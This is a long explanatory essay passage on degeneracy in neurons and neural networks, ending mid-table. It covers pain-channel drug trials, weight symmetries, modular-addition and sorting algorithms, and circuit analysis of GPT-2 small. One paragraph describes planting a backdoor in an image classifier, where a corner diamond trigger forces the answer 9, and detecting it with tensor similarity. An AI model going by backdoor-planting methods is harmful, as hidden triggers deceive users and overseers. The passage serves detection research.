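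Xie and colleagues tested directly whether the channels were interchangeable by blocking one and replacing it with a simulation of another. In this technique, *dynamic clamp*, a computer reads the cell's voltage, calculates the current the simulated channel would pass, and injects that current into the cell. Virtual Nav1.7 restored repeated firing in 3 of 3 fresh neurons whose Nav1.8 was blocked. Virtual Nav1.8 did the same in 4 of 4 older neurons whose Nav1.7 was blocked. The samples were small, and the researchers adjusted the amount of virtual channel for each cell. The experiment shows that the right amount of one channel can restore repeated firing when the other is blocked. The change over several days in culture is better evidence that neurons make such a switch themselves.

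In the simulations, the small amount of Nav1.7 in a fresh neuron starts the first spike and then inactivates. Nav1.8 opens only above the initial threshold, but the loss of Nav1.7 raises the threshold into that range, so Nav1.8 starts every later spike. Laboratories would therefore rank the channels differently depending on whether they studied single spikes or repeated firing, and waiting four days would change the result again. Xie and colleagues suspect that most of the conflicting studies in pain research are correct, but only under limited conditions.

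Measuring gene activity wouldn't have answered the question either. The neurons had more messenger RNA (the copy of a gene from which cells make protein) for Nav1.7 than for Nav1.8 at both ages. Only the amounts of protein switched as the firing did.

### Inflammation changes what the drug does

A similar shift happens in living animals. Xie and colleagues inflamed one hind paw of each mouse and collected neurons three days later. They blocked Nav1.7 first, then added the Nav1.8 blocker to neurons that were still firing repeatedly:

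| Mice | Stopped firing repeatedly when Nav1.7 was blocked | Of those still firing and tested further, stopped when Nav1.8 was blocked too |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 of 9 | 7 of 8 |
| Inflamed | 5 of 12 | 1 of 7 |

Six neurons from the inflamed mice kept firing with both channels blocked. Nav1.3 may have sustained the firing, but the experiment didn't test this. These six resemble network C, which has a spare route, while most of the fresh neurons from healthy mice depend on one part, as network A does. A drug developer who doesn't know which kind of neuron a patient has could easily choose the wrong channel to block.

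The shift also changed the drug's effect on pain. The Nav1.7 blocker made nine inflamed mice less sensitive to heat and touch but had no effect on six healthy ones. It stopped repeated firing in fewer than half of the neurons from inflamed mice, so it evidently doesn't have to silence every nociceptor to help. If human patients differ in the same way, a trial that mixes patients whose pain depends on Nav1.7 with patients whose pain doesn't could find little average benefit.

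### Other reasons the Nav1.7 drugs may have failed

The drugs may have failed because they blocked too few channels, which pharmacologists call poor *target engagement*, rather than because of degeneracy. One Nav1.7 blocker prevented the flare response, a reddening of the skin that nociceptors help to produce, so it must have reached at least some of its targets. But it may not have blocked enough of them to relieve pain.

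Side effects stopped some of the other drugs early. Nav1.7 is also present in sympathetic neurons, which help control automatic functions such as blood pressure. Blocking it there may disrupt these functions, so a dose high enough to treat pain could be too high to tolerate. However, people born without working Nav1.7 have normal automatic functions, which suggests their sympathetic neurons compensate for the loss.

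The explanation that most weakens the original case for Nav1.7 involves the body's own opioids. People who lack the channel have increased opioid signaling, and naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, can restore some of their ability to feel pain. So the mutation may cause painlessness partly through a mechanism that has little to do with whether nociceptors can fire, and a drug given to an adult might not reproduce that mechanism. Experiments in mice suggest that timing also matters. Deleting Nav1.7 throughout the body prevents pain from nerve injury, but not if researchers delete it in adulthood.

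These explanations can all be true, and the mouse experiments of Xie and colleagues can't show how much each contributed to the results of the human trials. The experiments do show that a drug can reach its target and still leave firing unchanged. The opioid findings also call for caution about ablation in general, because removing a part for a lifetime changes other things too.

### Is it better to change two conductances?

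If a neuron can keep firing without one channel, an obvious response is to change two things at once. Ratté, Zhu and colleagues (2014) studied this in *Criticality and degeneracy in injury-induced changes in primary afferent excitability*, using rat neurons that normally carry touch or muscle signals. After a nerve injury, touch neurons can contribute to pain from light contact. A healthy touch neuron fires a single spike when a stimulus begins, but injury can push it past a tipping point, after which it fires for as long as the stimulus lasts.

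*Identification of Molecular Pathologies Sufficient to Cause Neuropathic Excitability* (Rho and Prescott, 2012) had earlier used a computer model to predict that several different changes could each push a neuron past this point. Sodium current promotes repeated firing and potassium current opposes it, so either more sodium conductance or less potassium conductance should be enough. Ratté and colleagues found that blocking potassium channels caused repeated firing in 8 of 15 healthy touch neurons, and adding virtual sodium conductance did so in 9 of 19. When they made both changes together in eight neurons where neither had worked alone, seven fired repeatedly.

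That experiment produced the abnormal firing, but a drug has to stop it, and a single change was enough to do so. Adding virtual potassium conductance normalized 10 of 10 injured neurons, and a drug that reduces sodium current normalized 4 of 4. The argument for treating two targets therefore depends on whether the effect lasts. Neurons adjust their channels to keep their activity near a set level, and Ratté and colleagues suggest that injury may leave that level too high. If a drug blocks one channel, the cell may change others until the abnormal firing returns. The researchers' experiments were too brief to test this.

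Goaillard and Dufour (2014), in *The pros and cons of degeneracy*, add that changing both conductances moves the cell further from the tipping point than changing one by the same amount. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a cell fires repeatedly whenever its sodium conductance exceeds its potassium conductance, and that it later responds to treatment by adding 0.2 units of sodium conductance:

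| Treatment | Sodium | Potassium | At first | After the cell adds 0.2 sodium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.0 | Fires repeatedly | – |
| Sodium down by 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | Normal | Fires repeatedly |
| Sodium down by 0.6, potassium up by 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 | Normal | Normal |
| Sodium down by 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | Normal | Normal |

The combined treatment keeps working, but so does a double dose of the single treatment. In this simple case, the advantage of two targets is that each dose can stay small, which matters if large doses have side effects. Ratté and colleagues acknowledge that larger single changes might have worked in the eight neurons where smaller ones failed, if the drugs and equipment had allowed them.

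Blocking two channels may not be enough either. Goaillard and Dufour cite mice that lack both Nav1.7 and Nav1.8 in their pain-sensing neurons (nociceptors) and still develop pain after nerve injury. They suggest that potassium conductance may fall to compensate. But Xie and colleagues note that destroying the nociceptors doesn't prevent this kind of pain. Other neurons may therefore be carrying the signal, in which case no combination of drugs acting only on nociceptors would prevent it.

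The human evidence for drugs that act on several channels is limited but encouraging. Lacosamide, which acts on Nav1.3, Nav1.7 and Nav1.8, reduced pain in a trial of people with damage to their small nerve fibers. The trial didn't compare lacosamide with a drug that blocks only one channel, so it can't show that the extra targets helped.

### A single-channel drug that works

Suzetrigine, a selective Nav1.8 blocker from Vertex Pharmaceuticals, is the best counterexample to general pessimism about single-target drugs. The genetic evidence for targeting Nav1.8 was less consistent than the evidence for Nav1.7. Some patients with chronic pain have mutations that increase Nav1.8 activity, while at least one has a mutation that greatly reduces the channel's current.

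The main trials tested suzetrigine for 48 hours after bunion surgery or a tummy tuck. *Beyond Opioids* reports that only the highest of several doses beat placebo in the phase 2 trials. That dose also reduced pain significantly more than placebo in both larger phase 3 trials. Patients taking it typically reached a meaningful reduction, of at least two points on a ten-point scale, after 119 minutes in one trial and 240 in the other, compared with 480 minutes on placebo (*From ion channel biology to clinical practice*).

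Suzetrigine didn't relieve pain better than the opioid hydrocodone combined with acetaminophen, although it caused less nausea and vomiting. *Clinical Efficacy and Safety Profile of Suzetrigine* reports that one analysis of the bunion trial favored the opioid combination. Neither trial's design could establish that the two treatments were equally good.

The US Food and Drug Administration approved suzetrigine in 2025, only for moderate-to-severe acute pain. More than 1.6 million Americans have since taken it, according to *Vertex Pharmaceuticals Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Wilder, 2026).

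Its value for chronic pain is still uncertain. In a 12-week phase 2 trial in people with diabetic nerve damage, pain fell significantly at all three doses. Results from another phase 2 trial, in sciatica, came out in December 2024, and Zacks, an investment research firm, called them unimpressive. In May 2026, Vertex (2026) expected to finish enrolling patients in two phase 3 trials for diabetic nerve pain by the end of the year. The company is also developing Nav1.7 blockers, to use alone or with a Nav1.8 blocker, but hasn't yet tested them in people.

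### When is one target enough?

Suzetrigine's success in acute pain fits the mouse experiments fairly well. It blocks the channel that fresh nociceptors from healthy animals depend on, and the trials lasted only two days, which left little time for other channels to take over. The drug also didn't need to end pain altogether, since taking two points off a patient's pain score is useful. Someone removing a dangerous behavior from an AI model may need to remove it completely.

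But choosing the right channel doesn't guarantee success. Vertex's next Nav1.8 blocker, VX-993, failed in acute pain, and Pfizer stopped a dental pain trial of another because the drug was unlikely to work. More recently, Latigo's Nav1.8 blocker LTG-001 had positive phase 2 results, according to GMJ News' *Latigo's non-opioid pain drug shows promise in mid-stage trial* (2026). Because drugs aimed at the same channel have had such different results, the failure of one is weak evidence against its target.

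Surgery also causes inflammation, and in inflamed mice many nociceptors stopped depending on Nav1.8 within three days. If human neurons do the same, suzetrigine should become less effective as patients recover. *Suzetrigine, a NaV1.8 Inhibitor as a Novel Approach for Pain Therapy* describes a study of 256 patients who could take the drug for up to 14 days, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the drug's effect from ordinary healing.

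The diabetic nerve pain trials should be more informative. Lasting relief would show that blocking one channel can be enough even when neurons have time to adjust. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the neurons might have switched to other channels, or the pain might equally have come from neurons that never depended on Nav1.8.

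## Do networks trained on the same task end up with the same mechanism?

Artificial networks are easier to compare than lobsters. Researchers can train a hundred copies of a network that differ only in their random seed and read every weight in each one, whereas with lobsters they can measure only a few conductances in the animals they catch.

Networks trained on the same task almost always end up with different weights, but much of that difference doesn't reflect a different mechanism. The rest is harder to judge. In the best-studied task, modular addition (adding numbers on a clock face), two algorithms that seemed different now look more like variants of one. But networks trained to sort a list fall into two groups that respond differently to the same ablation and fail on different inputs.

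### Differences that are only relabelings

The hidden units in a layer have no natural order. If two of them swap places and each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, every later unit receives the same sum as before. A layer of 10 units has 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, all of which give the same output. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) identifies this symmetry as one obstacle to comparing separately trained language models.

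Layers that use the tanh function, a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, have a second symmetry. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), reversing the sign of everything that goes into a unit reverses its output, and reversing the unit's outgoing weights cancels the change. Each unit can flip or not, independently of the others, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs for 10 units. The total is

$$10!\times2^{10}=3{,}715{,}891{,}200$$

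settings that compute the same function in the same way.

Other symmetries are continuous. An attention head passes information through two matrices in a row, and only their product affects the output, so doubling every entry in the first and halving every entry in the second leaves the output unchanged.

Networks that differ only in how their units are labeled can easily seem to work differently. In *Pursuit of biomarkers of brain diseases*, Helson and Kumar (2025) trained two recurrent networks to add up the last five steps of a time series. Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and feed their own activity back in at each step. Both networks learned the task about equally well, with errors of 4.3 and 5.1. But when the researchers connected the first network's hidden units to the second network's output layer, the error rose to 61.3. They used this result to argue that healthy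 activity in one person's brain might be useless in another's.

That may be true of brains, but the experiment doesn't show that the two networks used different mechanisms. Suppose we copy network A (from the first section) and swap the order of the copy's two hidden units. The copy still has exactly the same mechanism as the original, but if we feed the original's hidden units into the copy's output unit, that unit subtracts the OR from the AND, so it never fires and gets two of the four inputs wrong.

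### Comparing weights despite the relabelings

One solution is to look for the order of units that brings two networks' weights closest together, then measure the remaining distance. Another is to compare the functions the weights define. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, do this with a measure called *tensor similarity*. It works for networks whose units multiply two weighted sums instead of applying a threshold or a curve like tanh. Such a network's output is a polynomial in its inputs, so a table of coefficients (a tensor) describes the function completely.

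For example, suppose two networks each multiply x by y. In one, the first sum picks out x and the second picks out y, while in the other it's the reverse. The first network's table has a 1 under "x, then y" and the second network's has a 1 under "y, then x", so the raw tables have a similarity of 0. Tensor similarity averages over the possible orders first, so each table has ½ in both places and the similarity is 1. In general, the score is 1 only if the two networks compute the same function, apart from a positive scale factor.

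Tensor similarity can detect changes that ordinary test inputs miss. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network to read house numbers, then trained it on data in which a small black diamond in the corner of an image meant that the answer was 9. The network learned this hidden trigger, or *backdoor*, and still read normal images well. The researchers then scored how sharply several measures separated copies of the network saved before the change from those saved after it. Comparing outputs on normal images scored 0.09. Tensor similarity scored 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for the digit 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond scored 0.62, but an investigator would have to know about the diamond first.

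Tensor similarity still compares functions rather than mechanisms, but it can detect many differences in mechanism because different mechanisms often disagree on inputs nobody planned for. For example, networks A and B agree on all four intended inputs, but when both input values are 0.4, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0. Two networks that took different steps but agreed on every possible input would still get a perfect score. The bigger practical limitation is that the measure requires networks built solely from multiplications and additions, and most language models aren't. The main tests also compared saved copies from one training run, so they don't show how well the measure works across seeds.

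Any method of this kind needs test cases with known answers. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes several explicit programs for one task and trains networks of different sizes to carry out each program, so the researchers know in advance which networks should count as the same.

### What does the loss landscape say about mechanisms?

A network's *loss* measures its errors, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The loss is like height in a landscape whose coordinates are the parameters. Relabeling the hidden units creates many separate valleys of the same shape. A valley can also have a flat floor, along which the parameters change but the loss doesn't. For example, if two hidden units always have the same activation, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so one weight can rise as the other falls by the same amount.

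In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) call a network degenerate when many choices of parameters implement the same function. This is the weakest of the four claims in the first section. To measure degeneracy, they start from *singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics associated with Sumio Watanabe. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, V(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the *learning coefficient*. A small λ means many settings are nearly as good as the best one.

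Two losses with two weights each show the difference. The loss w₁² + w₂² is zero only when both weights are zero. The settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. The loss (w₁w₂)² is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its solutions form a cross. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area with a loss below ε is

$$4\sqrt{\epsilon}\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right).$$

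For very small ε, the square root matters most, so λ = ½. At ε = 0.0001, the area around the cross is about 0.22 and the disc's area is about 0.0003, roughly 700 times smaller.

The theory concerns an idealized Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all parameter settings and updates on each of n examples. Its belief concentrates in regions with a low *free energy*, which is approximately

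$$F\approx nL+\lambda\log n,$$

where L is the lowest average loss in the region. The first term favors accuracy and the second favors roominess. With 1,000 examples and equal accuracy, a region with λ = ½ has a free energy about 3.5 lower than one with λ = 1, so it gets about 32 times as much belief from this term. A standard formula for choosing between statistical models has half the number of parameters in place of λ. In that sense, 2λ counts the parameters that matter, which is two for the disc and one for the cross.

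The *local* learning coefficient applies the same measure in the neighborhood of one trained network. It describes how much room there is around the network, but not how the network works. Suppose the two weights of the cross are consecutive links in a chain that should pass no signal. One network has weights (0, 3) and another has (3, 0). The local coefficient is ½ for both, but if we set the first weight to 1, the first network starts to pass a signal and the second still passes nothing.

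Bushnaq and colleagues identify other problems with using the coefficient for interpretability. Two networks can have the same loss but make different mistakes, so a region of equal loss may contain different functions. The coefficient is well defined only at a local minimum, which training often hasn't reached. It is also defined in the limit as ε goes to zero, so it counts only exactly equivalent networks, whereas researchers would usually like to ignore tiny differences.

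They propose measuring how far the outputs depart from the original network's, and stopping at some small ε. The coefficient depends on ε. For the loss 0.01w² + w⁴, it is about ¼ when ε is well above 0.0001 and about ½ when ε is well below. They leave open how to choose ε in general. With these changes, the coefficient would give a better estimate of how many settings produce nearly the same function, but those settings could still use different mechanisms, as the two chains do.

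### What makes recurrent networks more alike?

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks that neuroscientists use. The networks had to remember the last signal on each of several channels, compare two pulses separated by a delay, generate a sine wave of a requested frequency, or track a position from speed and direction. The standard setup was 50 networks per task, each with 128 hidden units. The researchers trained the networks until all those for a given task had a similarly low error.

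The researchers then measured degeneracy in three ways:

- For behavior, they doubled the length of the trial, or of the delay in the pulse task, and measured how much the networks' errors varied.
- For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to each network's activity that predicts the next step from the current one. They then compared the rules, allowing for rotations and reflections.
- For weights, they found the best reordering of the units and measured the distance between the networks' recurrent weights.

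| What increased | Dynamics | Weights | Behavior on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | More alike | More different | More alike |
| Feature learning | More alike | More different | More different |
| Network size | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Pressure toward sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning is how much training changes a network's internal features from the random ones it started with. The result for network size holds only if feature learning stays constant as network size changes. Larger networks normally have less feature learning, which can make their dynamics less alike.

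The effect of task complexity fits the *contravariance principle*, which predicts that harder tasks have fewer workable solutions. The simulated hippocampus showed a similar pattern, with very few random networks able to do the task. This is encouraging for anyone looking for shared mechanisms, since most tasks people care about are harder than remembering a few signals.

In contrast, the weights of trained networks differ more on harder tasks, but this is weaker evidence. Huang and colleagues think the difference grows partly because training moves the weights farther from where they started. Some of it may also come from sign flips, which tanh units permit without any change in what the network computes. The paper's distance measure allows for reordered units but not for these flips. If one of two connected units flips, a weight of 0.5 between them becomes −0.5, a difference of 1, while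 a weight of 2 becomes −2, a difference of 4. If harder tasks produce larger weights, flips would therefore increase the measured distance more on those tasks. It isn't clear how much this contributed.

Feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike on the training task but their errors on longer trials more varied, possibly because the networks fitted the training data too closely. So a researcher can't assume that networks with similar dynamics will fail in similar ways.

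An average distance also can't show whether the networks form one spread-out group or two tight ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that later studies look at tasks with several qualitatively different solutions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes such a case. Networks with the same task and loss developed different internal structures depending on their starting weights.

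### The clock and the pizza

The longest debate about whether networks share an algorithm concerns *modular addition*, where numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, so 8 + 6 = 2. Small networks learn this task perfectly, and people can work out the possible solutions by hand.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had found a small transformer that solved the task by placing the numbers on a circle and adding their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the *clock* algorithm and described a second one, the *pizza*. Both start by placing each number on a circle. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°.

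The clock adds the angles. The sum is 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, so adding two angles requires multiplication:

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y.$$

Attention can do the multiplying, because it scales what it copies by a weight that itself depends on the input.

The pizza instead finds the midpoint between the two points. For 8 and 6, the midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 210°. Doubling this angle gives 420° again, and so 2. For 1 + 1, the midpoint is at 30°, and doubling gives 60°. These two midpoints are on opposite sides of the center but on the same line through it, and so is the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 2. To double an angle t, the network can use the approximation

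$$\cos 2t\approx|\cos t|-|\sin t|.$$

Ordinary hidden units can compute absolute values easily, so the pizza doesn't need attention to multiply anything.

It does have a weakness. The sum 10 + 4 is also 2, but 10 and 4 are directly opposite each other on the face, so their midpoint is the center, which has no direction. This shows up in the scores the two algorithms give to a candidate answer c:

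$$\text{clock: }\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)\qquad\text{pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

where w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The extra factor is 1 when a and b are equal and 0 when they're opposite. Networks get around the problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is opposite on one circle is closer together on another. These circles work in parallel, which is already a hint that one network can contain several routes to an answer.

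Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one that gave every position the same fixed weight. When they edited each network's input so that only one circle remained, the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to zero for some values of a − b, as expected for the pizza mechanism, while the other network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. In the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. Across networks trained with different mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention, the switch from one pattern to the other was fairly abrupt.

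This looked like strong evidence for two mechanisms, and there seemed to be more, because only 34.31% of the one-layer networks that learned the task had circular embeddings, as did about 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves. The test for circularity was strict, so some networks that failed it may have had nearly circular embeddings. Even so, it's odd that *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites this study among its evidence that a circular arrangement is a robust regularity across modular-addition networks.

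In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas both implement the same abstract algorithm. The algorithm is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Suppose that an answer modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

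Each group of neurons works with one circle and narrows the answer to a set of numbers that are close together on it. Combining several groups leaves a single candidate. The sets are usually only approximate, because a prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors that would make them exact. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed to separate the right answer from the others by a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found about that many circles in trained clocks, pizzas and simpler networks. When the modulus was 66, the networks favored circles that correspond to its factors, as in the Chinese remainder theorem.

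McCracken and colleagues make a good case for a shared description, but they don't settle whether the networks share a mechanism. They compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a method for searching a graph, which programmers can implement in different ways. They accept that very different clock and pizza circuits might compute the same features, in which case the same ablation could still affect the circuits differently.

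A few months later, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, an overlapping team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined the signals entering the first layer of neurons after attention in the example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. A clock would place the signals for one circle on the circle's edge, but the supposed clock network spread them over a filled disc, almost exactly as the pizza network did. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with fixed attention and those with ordinary attention were again nearly the same on this team's measures. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

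The researchers found one architecture that differed. When a network received the two numbers, a and b, side by side instead of added together, its signals formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which needs four dimensions, while the disc needs two. The researchers still count this as universality because flattening the torus in a particular way gives the disc. That seems generous, because the torus network's first layer records a and b separately, so a researcher could patch one without changing the other, whereas the disc has already combined them.

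The newer evidence makes it look unlikely that the two kinds of transformer use separate algorithms. However, the networks did respond differently to the single-circle experiment, and their similar first-layer signals alone don't explain why. Some evidence also suggests that the shared solution doesn't depend on the training method. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained on modular addition with different learning rules agreed with one another about as well as networks trained with the same rule from different seeds.

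### Two ways to sort a list

Sorting is a much clearer example of separate mechanisms. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to sort 16 different numbers. The networks had two layers with one attention head each, although one layer is enough for the task. They were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. All of them learned to sort random lists of 16 numbers perfectly.

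When the researchers removed the second attention head from networks trained to sort lists, some kept sorting perfectly and others got almost no lists right, with few in between. In one set of 100 networks, 26 needed the second head. This difference can't be explained by the networks having relabeled versions of the same mechanism, because reordering units or flipping signs wouldn't change how a network performs without the second head.

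The two-stage networks, which use both heads, sorted longer lists almost perfectly, while the single-stage networks failed. The single-stage networks seem to have failed because they have trouble with numbers that are close together, and longer lists drawn from the same range are necessarily more crowded. Even at the length they were trained on, they couldn't sort a run of consecutive numbers, such as 41 to 56 in scrambled order. Random short lists almost never look like that, so training accuracy didn't reveal the problem.

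In a single-stage network, the first head spreads its attention over several candidates for the next number, and the later MLP blocks apparently select one. In most two-stage networks, the first head handles small gaps between numbers and the second handles larger ones. For gaps in between, the first head seems to give the second an upper limit, which leaves the second head fewer numbers to search. On lists eight times the training length, the first head of a two-stage network attended noticeably to about 3.1 numbers, compared with 8.7 in a single-stage network.

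Small changes in the scale of the random starting weights determined which solution the networks learned. The usual scale was 0.01 in both layers. Raising it to 0.013 in the second layer made all 100 networks two-stage, but after raising it to 0.012 in the first layer, none were. The range of numbers in the task also affected the solution. Nearly every network was single-stage with a range of 64, while most were two-stage with a range of 512.

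The more elaborate solution is not always better. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks to find the smallest number in a list, the networks that used only one head did better on longer lists. In a third task, making change with coins, networks relied on the second head to varying degrees and didn't fall clearly into two groups. The two-stage sorters also differed from one another, since most could still handle adjacent numbers without the second head but a minority couldn't. The number of mechanisms therefore depends partly on how finely one classifies the networks.

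### Do language models converge?

The *universality hypothesis* is the idea that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar features and circuits. Much interpretability research depends on some version of it, because few people would study GPT-2 small so closely if its circuits existed only there.

Early support came from small networks. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed that a generalization of the clock's angle addition could account for a family of mathematical operations, including ways of shuffling a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, Dashiell Stander and colleagues later took apart networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and found that they used *cosets*, sets much like the lists of numbers that share a remainder. McCracken and colleagues now see cosets as evidence for their own version of universality, though they haven't tested the many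 operations between modular addition and shuffling. The hypothesis survived, but the proposed universal algorithm changed, which is a reason to be careful about announcing another one.

For language models, much of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of models published with copies saved throughout training. In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models and found that the circuits developed along similar paths in models of different sizes, as Trott (2025) reports in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Trott points out that circuits can also be the same in their function, position, connections to other parts, or region of weight space.

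Trott studied when and where networks develop a very simple kind of attention head, one that attends to the previous token. He used nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. In all four sizes, these heads typically appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the heads developed. Their positions varied more. The study measured only which tokens the heads attend to, which isn't enough to establish what they do.

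*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found a similar split for a more interesting ability, working out the meaning of ambiguous words. Different seeds of the smallest Pythia model acquired it at about the same pace, but the most important heads were in different layers. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, but its layer isn't, because a head in layer 2 can't use the output of layer 3. The wiring therefore did differ between seeds, although the same mechanism might have formed at a different depth.

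Bali and colleagues made a much larger comparison, training language models in 26 configurations, with 50 copies of each smaller model and 5 of each model the size of GPT-2 small. For each attention head, they looked for the most similar head in the same layer of each of the other copies, judging similarity by which words the heads attended to. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again toward the end. The drop was larger in models with more layers.

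Part of the dip may come from how they matched heads. Heads in the early and late layers resemble their own neighbors more, so it's easier to find a good match for them even if the match does a different job. Heads can also divide the same work differently without changing the overall computation. That would fit the study's finding that the residual stream, which collects the output of all the heads, was much more consistent between copies than the heads were. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) likewise found very similar large-scale structure in four seeds, but didn't investigate the smaller differences closely.

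In deeper layers, the inconsistent heads tended to be more important to the model than the other heads in their layer. Training with AdamW and weight decay, which keeps weights small, made heads considerably more consistent. Without a measure like this, an engineer who finds an important middle-layer head in one training run can't count on finding its counterpart in the next, even with the same data and architecture.

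## Can several circuits in one model each perform the same task?

Researchers have found dozens of circuits within a single network that each perform the same task perfectly, when the network is small enough to check exhaustively. In GPT-2 small, they have found two circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) that share only 4.1% of their edges.

These circuits perform the task when researchers switch off the rest of the network, but it's much less clear that they are separate mechanisms. Circuits in GPT-2 small overlap far more when they have to match the model's full output, and they seem to depend on a few shared edges. Nobody seems to have checked whether the same search would succeed in an untrained copy of the model.

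### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logic tasks, including XOR, the task that networks A and B perform in the first section. Their example network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could test every possible circuit.

They examined two strategies that researchers also use on larger models. One is to find a circuit and then work out what each of its units computes. The other is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for units that carry out its intermediate steps. To test a match, researchers patch those units and check whether the output changes as it should under the algorithm.

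Each strategy can produce more than one answer in two ways, and all four happened in the XOR network:

| Strategy | What wasn't unique | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | The circuit | 85 |
| Circuit first | What the units in a circuit compute | 535.8 interpretations per circuit, on average |
| Algorithm first | The algorithm | Both of the two tested |
| Algorithm first | Where the algorithm is in the network | 159 placements for the two algorithms together |

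When the hidden layers grew from two units wide to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the other strategy. No network had exactly one circuit with one interpretation. The true numbers are higher, because the researchers skipped the circuits that used most of the network.

But many of these explanations barely differ. The researchers counted every circuit that got all the answers right, so adding a useless unit to a working circuit gives another circuit. The interpretations have a similar problem. For one circuit in another XOR network, the researchers list 24 interpretations. Two of them differ only in what the output unit computes from the two units that feed it, p and q. In one it computes "not p", and in the other "q and not p". These give different results only when p and q are both 0, which never happens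 in that network. Other interpretations on the list differ in how high an activation has to be to count as a 1. These are several descriptions of one mechanism, as with the network that could be either a counter or a piece of logic.

The study shows that getting every answer right is not enough to single out one circuit. Training networks on harder tasks helps somewhat. Méloux and colleagues found significantly fewer explanations when they increased the number of logic functions a network had to compute at once from one to four, which fits the principle that harder tasks have fewer workable solutions.

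The researchers also trained a larger network to tell images of 0 from images of 1, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They take this as a sign that the problem persists in larger networks. However, they had made those layers only three units wide so that they could enumerate the circuits. They were therefore still testing a tiny network, though it received its input from a larger one.

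### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has far too many possible circuits to list. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, instead used a search that gives each of its roughly 32,500 edges an on-off switch. The search adjusts the switches gradually, much as training adjusts weights, while the model's own weights stay fixed. It tries to minimize

$$L=L_{\text{fidelity}}+\lambda_sL_{\text{sparsity}}+\lambda_cL_{\text{complete}}+\lambda_oL_{\text{overlap}}(R).$$

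The fidelity term penalizes wrong answers and the sparsity term penalizes keeping many edges. The completeness term penalizes a circuit if the rest of the model can still do the task without it. The λs weight the penalties.

The overlap term is the new part. After finding one circuit, R, the researchers search again with the penalty

$$L_{\text{overlap}}(R)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e),$$

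where |E| is the number of edges in the model, l_e is the adjustable setting of edge e's switch, and σ turns that setting into a number between 0 and 1. The penalty grows as the new search turns on more of the edges in R.

To test a circuit, Chen and colleagues set the signal on every other edge to zero and checked whether the model still scored the right name above the wrong one. Their two circuits for IOI did so every time:

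| | Edges | Accuracy of the circuit alone | Accuracy of the model without the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit 1 | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
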